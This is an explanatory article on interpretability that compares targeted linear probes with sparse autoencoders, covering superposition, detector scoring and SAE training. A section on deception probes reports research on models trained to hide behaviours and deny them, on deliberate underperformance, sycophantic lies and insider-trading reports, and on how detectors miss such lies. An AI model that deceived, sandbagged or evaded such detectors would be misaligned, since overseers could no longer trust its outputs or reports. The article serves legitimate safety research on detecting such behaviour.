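# Targeted and untargeted interpretability methods: concept probes compared with sparse autoencoders

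## Activations, concepts and the two kinds of method

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Whoever runs a large language model can record every number it computes between the prompt and the answer, but these numbers are hard to interpret because no engineer assigned them meanings. What they represent developed during training, which adjusted the model only to improve its outputs.

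Researchers go about this in two broad ways. With a targeted method, they pick one concept in advance, such as "the user intends harm", and fit a tool that finds it. With an untargeted method, they fit a tool that breaks the model's internal numbers into many parts, and only afterwards try to work out what each part stands for. Linear probes are the usual example of a targeted method, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual example of an untargeted one.

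### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call the vector that is updated in this way the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation.

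A layer has two parts. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the update like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

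Here $h_\ell$ holds the vectors of all the tokens after layer $\ell$. Since every step is an addition, the residual stream after layer 20 is the starting vectors plus everything the first 20 layers added.

An activation halfway through the model can contain a good deal of information about the whole prompt, not only about its own token. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, using its activations at layer 20. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score generally worked best, but using only the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well. They suspect that information about the harm collects at that token.

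The question "does this user intend harm?" suits a comparison of the two kinds of method because it is both practical and complex. The label describes the request, not the model's reaction to it, so a harmful request is still labelled harmful when a jailbreak (wording designed to get round the model's refusals) succeeds.

### Concepts as directions

A concept such as harmful intent could correspond to a single neuron or to a direction in activation space. Early researchers hoped to match concepts to single neurons, but the results were mixed because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) recounts that later studies found directions easier to interpret. In the residual stream, there is also no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single entry, because no operation there treats individual entries as special.

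A direction is a fixed set of weights over all the entries. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a model of three neurons. If its activations over many contexts about cats average [0.8, 0, 0.35], the line from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction". Multiplying a new activation by this average entry by entry, then adding the products, measures how strongly the activation points that way. An activation of [1, 0.5, 0.4] gives 0.94, and one of [0, 1, 0.2] gives 0.07.

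The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions like this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark on linear representations of place and time, and by Marks and Tegmark on a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements across many topics. Barez and colleagues call a concept linear only if the reading along the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

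They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. On the strong version directions are the best representation for every concept, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on this input. On the weak version this holds for some concepts only. The weak version has plenty of support, including the success of linear probes on many models and concepts. The strong one has counterexamples. A small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic), for instance, turned out to be using a Fourier transform, which is a poor fit for one direction per number. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis a family, whose members differ in which representations they count as the same.

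A linear probe for harmful intent requires only that the weak version hold for harmful intent. A sparse autoencoder is trained to represent every activation as a sum of directions, so it relies on something much closer to the strong version.

### Superposition

A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to represent far more than $d$ concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit the extra concepts in by letting directions overlap. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes these directions as almost at right angles, which causes some interference between concepts.

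Three concepts in a plane, with directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart, illustrate interference. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Treating negative readings as "absent" gives the right answer. If the first two are present together, each at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The same rule still gives the right answer, but each of the two concepts looks half as strong as it is. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

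Two dimensions leave little room for separate directions, but in a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by less than 2 per cent. A great many directions can therefore share the space, as long as few are in use at once. This is why untargeted methods use dictionaries with many more directions than the activation has entries, and why they emphasize sparsity, meaning that only a few of those directions are active on any one token.

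Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings do not prove it, since Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Tools that assume superposition can also return sensible-looking components where there is none.

### What makes a method targeted or untargeted

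*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction under different names. "Concept-based interpretability" starts from a concept and looks for the parts of the network that match it, while "reverse engineering" starts from the parts and looks for their roles. We can tell which kind a method is from its input data, what its training objective rewards, and its output.

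A probe for harmful intent is trained on activations from prompts that someone has sorted into harmful and harmless. Smith and colleagues used 4,046 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The training objective rewards separating the two groups by any pattern in the activations that distinguishes them. The result is one direction, which gives each new prompt a single score. Users know what the score is meant to measure because they chose the labels.

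A sparse autoencoder is trained on activations from a large body of general text, with no labels for which passages involve harm. It is trained to rebuild each activation closely from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set. It produces a dictionary of directions and, for each token, a short list of the latents that are active and how strongly. Some of the autoencoders that Smith and colleagues trained had about 131,000 latents. The latents have no names, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate a latent to learn what it stands for.

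Someone with the harm question would then have to search the dictionary. They might find one latent that is active on harmful requests, or nothing very close. They might also find a handful of latents, for things like danger, violence and profanity, that together come close, which is what Smith and colleagues had expected. The dictionary also holds latents for thousands of things nobody asked about. Some may not be concepts in the everyday sense, since a network can use a distinction that people have no word for. No one could write the labels needed to train a probe for such a distinction.

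Targeted methods are usually supervised, meaning they learn from labels, and untargeted methods are usually unsupervised, but there are exceptions in both directions. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite receive consistent probabilities. It uses no labels for which of the two is true, but it is targeted because it looks for one chosen concept. Sharkey and colleagues note that it still needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

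Labels can also be used after an untargeted method has run. For example, someone might train an SAE without labels, then use a few thousand labelled prompts to pick the latent that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is a mixture of the two kinds of method, because the dictionary is learned without labels but the latent is chosen with them. Such mixtures are common. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observes that SAEs need no labels to extract their concepts but are still useful on labelled data. When a paper reports that "SAEs" did well or badly at detection, the method tested was usually a mixture of this sort.

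### Scoring a detector

Most comparisons of detectors use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives three harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 12 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

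AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks positives above negatives. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold or on how rare positives are, so it can make a detector look better than it is. If 100 of a million prompts are harmful, a detector that catches 90 of them and flags 1 per cent of the rest can have an AUROC well above 0.95, yet more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

The source of the test data also matters. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ in kind, as real users' prompts nearly always will. If every harmless prompt in the training data is a question and every harmful one is an instruction, a detector that only checks for a missing question mark gets an AUROC of 1, both on that data and on new prompts from the same source. Its AUROC drops to 0.5, counting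 ties as half, on data where half of each group are questions.

The question mark is a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in the original data but not elsewhere. Smith and colleagues distinguish it from noise, which fails to predict the label even on new examples from the same source, and from true signal, which predicts it everywhere. More data of the same kind helps with noise but not with spurious correlations. Their data had a version of the question-mark problem because only the Alpaca prompts contained questions.

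The out-of-distribution test differed from the training data in several ways. The prompts came from other collections, including one of harmless requests that look toxic. The jailbreaks were not in the training data. Some prompts wrapped harmful text in an innocent task, such as repeating it in capitals, so that a classifier could not rely on alarming words alone. A linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. These scores are high for such a simple tool, but the team had already removed the spurious cues they knew of from the data, and a probe trained on the uncleaned version would presumably have done worse. Classifiers that used one or a few SAE latents did worse than the probe on the out-of-distribution prompts.

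### What each kind costs

Before training a probe, researchers must define the concept precisely enough to collect examples with and without it. They must repeat this for each new concept, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that a single concept can take substantial effort. The contexts in the examples also limit how good the probe can be. Once the examples exist, though, training takes little compute, and the probe can detect the concept as precisely as the labels allow.

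Most of the work in using a dictionary of latents comes at the start, in training the SAE. After that, the user can investigate any number of questions with it, including ones nobody had thought of beforehand. Some models already have published SAEs, such as Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma models. But each answer tends to be less precise than one from a purpose-built probe, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no consistent gain from adding SAEs to simpler classifiers, although SAEs did better on a few datasets.

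The common view in 2026 follows fairly directly from this. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised tools such as probes when the concept is crisp and known in advance, and SAEs for exploring what a model's activations contain. But a probe may not need a crisp concept. The probe found harmful intent even though that notion is fuzzy and depends a lot on who writes the labels.

This division leaves out the case where people know exactly what they want to detect but cannot get data that isolate it. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks gave this case more weight than finding problems nobody anticipated, which he guessed accounts for only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability. For example, a model might answer with what it has learned is correct or with what the human believes is correct, and the two look identical on any question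 where the human is right. Labels on those questions do little to distinguish the two, so a probe has little to learn from, but a dictionary might at least contain them as separate latents. Another participant doubted that this would come up much in practice, because anyone willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into building better data.

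## How a probe for one concept is built and how it can mislead

Labelled examples are a probe's only source of information about the concept, so better data helps. Most problems with probes also start with those examples.

### Collecting examples and choosing where to look

Builders usually start with contrastive pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the concept. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used such pairs in 2025 for a well-known deception probe, which Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026). Each training text is a simple factual statement that follows a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The system prompt calls for honesty in one half of the pair and deception in the other. The recipe drops the last five words of the statement and uses the activations at the five tokens before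 the cut. Those tokens are the same in both halves, so any difference in the activations has to come from the instruction.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting one half of a pair from the other cancels whatever the two share. But the subtraction keeps every difference, including unintended ones. The Apollo pairs differ in their instructions, which doesn't establish whether a model given the second instruction is really deceiving anyone.

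The next choice is which layer to probe. Most people train a probe at every layer, or every few layers, and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. There seems to be no reliable shortcut. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) searched the layers of four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model and found the best one 31, 97, 48 and 44 per cent of the way through the network, from the smallest model to the largest. For each model, the uncertainty range for the best layer covered most of the network, so many layers probably work about equally well.

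A text has one activation per token, but the detector must produce one score per text. Suppose a probe scores the four tokens of a short reply at 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1. The last token alone gives 0.1, the mean gives 0.85 and the maximum gives 3.0. The last token suits questions about the whole prompt, such as the one about harmful intent. The mean is steadier, but it dilutes a lie that takes up one phrase. The maximum catches that phrase, but it has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long text.

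Attention pooling learns from the data how much each token should count. It fits a second vector $v$ alongside the probe's direction $w$ and scores the text as

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(w \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{v \cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{v \cdot h_u}}$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The weights $a_t$ add up to 1, and tokens whose activations point along $v$ get the most weight. The cost is about twice as many numbers to fit from the same labels.

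Researchers can also add a token that is more useful to probe. For their second probe, Cooney and colleagues asked the model, after its reply, whether it had lied in its last message. They trained and scored this probe only at the token where the model answered yes or no.

### Fitting the direction

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability:

$$p(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

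Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. The sum penalises confident wrong answers. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. It is there because a linear classifier on activations with 4,000 entries can fit practically any labelling of 4,000 examples, even a random one. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence of anything.

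Difference in means needs no training at all. The direction is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

and the score is again $w \cdot h$.

Logistic regression and the difference between class averages often give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For compassion, the average over layers was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama but only 0.80 on Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. When classes overlap, logistic regression chooses a direction that differs from the line between their averages if doing so improves classification.

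### Why the best detector need not be the best direction for steering

A two-entry example shows where the tilt comes from. The activations average (0, 0) without the concept and (2, 0) with it. Each entry has noise with standard deviation 1, and the noise in the two entries has a correlation of 0.9, so when the first entry is high by chance, the second nearly always is too. The second entry alone contains no information about the concept.

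The difference-in-means probe points along (1, 0), so its score uses only the first entry. The class averages of that score are 2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

The second entry is a good measure of the noise in the first, though, so we can subtract most of that noise. Take the score $x_1 - 0.9\,x_2$. The class averages are still 2 apart, because the second entry averages 0 in both classes, but the variance falls from 1 to

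$$1 + 0.9^2 - 2(0.9)(0.9) = 0.19$$

The standard deviation is now about 0.44, so the classes lie about 4.6 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is above 0.999. A text without the concept might have the activation (1.5, 1.4). A probe that used only the first entry would wrongly flag this text, because 1.5 is closer to 2 than to 0. The new score is 1.5 − 1.26 = 0.24, which is close enough to 0 for the text to be classified correctly.

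No linear score does better here. When both classes have the same Gaussian noise, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

which works out as (1, −0.9). Logistic regression would arrive at the same direction with enough data and light regularisation.

Suppose someone wants to steer the model by adding the concept to an activation at (0, 0). On average, the concept itself moves such an activation to (2, 0). Adding the detector's direction, scaled to give the same first entry, moves it to (2, −1.8). The noise almost never combines a high first entry with a low second one, and only about one in 5,000 genuine examples of the concept lies that far from their average. The later layers would therefore receive an activation unlike those that ordinary text produces. The direction of the concept's average shift is probably better for steering,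 even though it is a worse detector.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from brain recordings, and a pattern, the way the signal shows up in those recordings. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get equally strong weights, although the second contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the brain signal could therefore operate in the wrong place.

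They also show that, for a single filter $w$, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data. In the two-entry example, this turns (1, −0.9) back into a vector along (1, 0). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applies the same algebra to language models, with the filter and the difference in means as the two ends of a family of directions. The algebra describes only how the activations vary, but which direction steers best in a real model also depends on how the later layers process it.

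### Setting a threshold and testing

A detector also needs a threshold above which it flags text. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary, harmless text and choose the threshold that flags 1 per cent of it. Apollo did this for its probe using replies to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

The threshold is easy to set incorrectly. Cooney and colleagues found that Apollo's released code set it using individual token scores pooled across all the replies, whereas the detector scores each reply by the mean of its token scores. Apollo had reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Correcting the threshold, without changing the probe's direction, reduced that figure to 73.2 per cent.

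The last step is an out-of-distribution test. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* includes eight such tests, some of which change the language of the prompts or replace historical figures with cartoon characters.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

The oldest worry about probing is that a probe's accuracy may come from what the probe itself learns rather than from information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). At the time, researchers mostly probed for grammar, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb. A flexible probe could do well by memorising each word's usual part of speech, even if the activations encoded only which word it was and nothing more about its grammar.

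A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word appears, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective throughout the text. The model never learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 on the control, and another scores 95 and 70, the second is better evidence about the model, despite its lower accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

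Critics soon found problems with the check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but gets only one tag in a control task, so the task rewards pure memorising and doesn't look much like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method that other tests had rated the most selective scored 74 per cent on the control task, which would have made it the least selective. The paper's explanation is that the activations may still contain the information needed to predict random labels.

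A deception probe gives one label to a whole reply, so word-by-word control tasks don't carry over directly. The simple equivalent is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs this control and a random-direction control on difference-in-means probes. Those probes are fitted on a separate dataset, so they can't memorise the data they score. Memorising is therefore a smaller worry for today's linear probes than it was in 2019, as long as the test examples are new.

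### Information the model does not use

A probe can also find real information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for a direction linked to capitulation, where a model gives up its answer. In one model the probe scored 0.632, which was statistically significant, but removing its direction changed nothing. Removing a direction with a score of 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the share of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Probes with higher scores may be more likely to find directions that affect behaviour, but three cases are too few to set a cut-off.

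In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a logistic probe identified cases where an error propagated through a model's written reasoning. Adding the probe's direction to the activations, at a range of positive and negative strengths, had no more effect than adding random directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction that separated truth from falsehood in every domain tested, but steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers. Steering along domain-specific directions worked better.

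Results like these don't rule out that the model uses the information. A direction found by logistic regression may be a good filter but a poor pattern, as in the two-entry example, and the model may encode the same information elsewhere. High probe accuracy is good evidence that the information is present, but quite weak evidence that the model uses it.

### Labels that follow the prompt

A probe can also accurately detect a concept other than the intended one. Kumar built a dataset from 1,000 factual questions, asking each once under a system prompt calling for honesty and once under one calling for false answers. Kumar labelled the responses according to the prompt, but the model answered correctly in 29 to 41 per cent of the cases labelled deceptive.

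On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for real lies and 0.999 for the failed ones, though the failed lies should have lowered its score. The probe was evidently detecting the state that the deceptive prompt produced, whether or not a lie followed. Kumar notes that this state could be something like an intention to deceive, or just a record of which prompt the model had received.

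A probe that transfers perfectly between topics may still have learned something other than the intended concept. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography, science or history had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other subjects. But each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared.

A change in writing style can also make a probe fail. Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and poetry. On the largest model, probes trained on plain text did no better than chance on these answers. When the training data included four of the styles, the probes averaged 0.983 on the other four. The original training data were therefore too narrow, and adding a few styles fixed that problem. But the models told all of these lies because prompts asked for them, so the results are weak evidence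 of how well the probes would detect lies a model tells without being asked.

### Why true labels for deception are hard to get

Varied examples don't help if nobody can tell which ones are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is the main obstacle. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome, and they describe three ways of mislabelling it.

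A model's false answer may not be a lie. First, the answer may be a reflex. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Second, the model may be acting. One prompt from the MASK honesty benchmark makes the model a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. Third, the prompt may change what the model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false claim to be Qwen was perhaps not a lie.

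Labellers could instead rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If it contains a plan to deceive, the label is fairly reliable. But every positive example then has the plan written out, so testing on these examples can't show whether the detector works when a model deceives without writing out its plan.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as treating the user as female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. As safeguards, they kept only replies whose reasoning showed the belief, then tested some of the models on tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires guessing the speaker's gender. The gender models behaved as intended in 60 per cent of such cases on one base model and 78 per cent on a newer one, which is decent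 evidence of a real belief. The researchers acknowledge that there is still a circularity, because showing that a model is lying requires some existing way to detect the lie. Their test therefore includes only lies that at least one method can catch.

### How well truth and deception probes transfer

Several teams have tested probes on kinds of falsehood absent from their training data. The most useful comparison is with a probe trained directly on the new kind, because it shows whether the model's activations contain the information needed to detect it.

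| Source | Model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | True and false statements | Lies that agree with the user | 0.62 | above 0.95 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama 3.1 8B | Roleplayed deception | Deliberate underperformance | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 4B | Roleplayed deception | Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.85 | 1.00 |
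| Kumar | Gemma 3 27B | Roleplayed deception | Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The information was present every time, but the transferred probe mostly missed it in three of the four rows. In the last row it did worse than guessing, usually scoring honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

Ying and colleagues tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes transferred well among all five. They failed on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to match the one the user prefers, and on prompts that told the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all of these kinds together worked on all of them, so a general truth direction does exist, but training on one kind doesn't reliably find it.

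How well a probe transferred depended on how it compared with the probe trained on the test data. They measured this with a version of cosine similarity that takes the covariance of the test data into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. It can explain transfer only after the fact, because finding $w_B$ requires labels for the new kind.

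*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes how deep the gap between sycophancy and other falsehood goes, attributing it to differences in prompt format and to overfitted probes. With identical templates for both tasks and a smaller shared set of directions, transfer reached an AUROC of 0.83 on a Gemma model, so format probably accounts for some of the gap. But the two directions were still only partly aligned. Ying and colleagues also found that transfer to sycophantic lies was better before a model's chat training (0.74 before and 0.62 after on the 70B model), which suggests that chat training moves the two directions apart.

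Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that deception is not a single direction. One argument for this is that probes restricted to the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But I would not expect the direction of greatest variation to be the deception direction, and the ordinary logistic probe, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The probes' failures to transfer are much better evidence for the claim.

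In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) searched the first 100 principal components of the activations for a small subset on which a probe trained on roleplay would also work in other settings. Using 8 to 15 components raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.83 on the underperformance data, and from 0.71 to 0.93 on reports by a model that had traded on inside information. The search used labels from the new setting, so these figures are an upper limit. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what they represented, without those labels, the AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.88. Most of the components that the original probe weighted most heavily were not among those that transferred.

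The hardest test uses lies that come from training rather than from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues first tested their detectors on prompted lies across 31 models, and the detectors generally did better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on their 13 trained models and measured balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and the probe that uses a follow-up question fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

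Part of that drop comes from the threshold, which was set on everyday instructions and didn't suit the trained models. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on those models, so they ranked lies above honest replies more often than not. The Apollo probe also did badly when a prompt, rather than training, produced the same hidden behaviours about gender, so it already struggled with this kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline. A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the chain of thought.

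## How sparse autoencoders and other reconstruction-based tools work

Unlike a probe for deception, an SAE doesn't depend on anyone's labels for deception, because its training rewards only a close reconstruction of each activation from a few latents.

### One activation through a sparse autoencoder

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $z$, a list with one strength for each latent. The decoder turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

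$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the weights that detect one latent, and $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. The reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat h$, is the part of $h$ that the sum misses.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, since each row of the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation, just as a probe does. The paper also applies Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns. The decoder direction is the pattern, so it is a better guide to what a latent represents than the encoder weights, which are filters and may include corrections for other things in the activation.

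Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. The average of that number over many tokens is the SAE's L0.

Suppose activations have two entries and a trained SAE has three latents, for French text, legal text and French legal text. To keep the arithmetic short, each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, and there are no offsets. A token in a French contract has the activation (3, 4.2).

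| Latent | Direction | Reading | Threshold | Strength in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Legal text | (0, 1) | 4.20 | 4.5 | 0 |
| French legal text | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.16 | 5.0 | 5.16 |

Only the last reading exceeds its threshold. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5.16 and returns (3.096, 4.128), which leaves an error of (−0.096, 0.072). The squared error is 0.0144, about 0.05% of the activation's squared length of 26.64, so the reconstruction is very good.

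A different code would rebuild this activation perfectly, but with two active latents, "French text" at 3 and "legal text" at 4.2. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the single latent gives a loss of 0.114 and the pair gives 0.2, so training favours the single latent. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the single latent gives 0.019 and the pair gives 0.010, so training favours the pair. The researcher's choice of $\lambda$ therefore partly determines whether French legal text gets its own latent.

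### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The number of active latents is awkward to use in training because a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same. Researchers commonly deal with this in three ways.

The oldest method penalises the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 norm, instead of the count. The penalty term becomes $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, which changes smoothly with the weights. It pushes weak latents to zero, but it also makes strong ones too weak, an effect called shrinkage. For example, if a single latent's true strength is 4 and $\lambda = 1$, a value of 4 gives no error and a penalty of 4. A value of 3.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 3.5, for a lower total of 3.75. In general, the best value is the true strength minus $\lambda/2$. Builders also have to fix the length of the decoder directions, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every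 strength and doubling the length of every direction.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets L0 directly. Because it drops the penalty, the remaining strengths don't shrink. But every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or the most informative word in the passage. The BatchTopK variant keeps the largest readings across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of latents can vary between tokens and $k$ is the average per token.

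JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The older ReLU function sets negative readings to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It can impose a higher cut-off only through a negative offset, which lowers every reading that passes. With an offset of −5, ReLU would reduce the example's reading of 5.16 to 0.16, whereas JumpReLU leaves it at 5.16. Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU together with the penalty on the count. To train such SAEs, Smith and colleagues use straight-through estimators, which replace the sudden step with a gentler slope in the calculation of how to change the thresholds.

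### How latents get their names

The obvious way to name a latent is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages that activate the latent most. If they are all recipes, "recipes" is a reasonable first guess.

The strongest examples can mislead, though, because a latent that is strongly active on recipes might also be weakly active on any list of instructions. The choice of text matters too, and Jørgensen and Hansen cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which a neuron's apparent meaning varied with the dataset searched.

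Because there are tens of thousands of latents, people have another language model read most of the examples and label the latents automatically. In a standard procedure, which Smith and colleagues follow, the labelling model receives the texts that activate a latent most strongly, further examples from each range of activation strength, and some random texts on which the latent is inactive. It then describes the kind of text that activates the latent.

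A plausible description can still be wrong, so the procedure also scores how well the description predicts the latent's behaviour. The language model gets a fresh set of texts without their activation values and uses the description to estimate how strongly the latent responds to each one. The score is the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the true values, which compares only their order. If the true order of four texts is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the estimates put them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the score is 0.8. A description that doesn't help order the texts scores about 0. A low score can mean that the latent has no simple meaning or that the labelling model missed the meaning.

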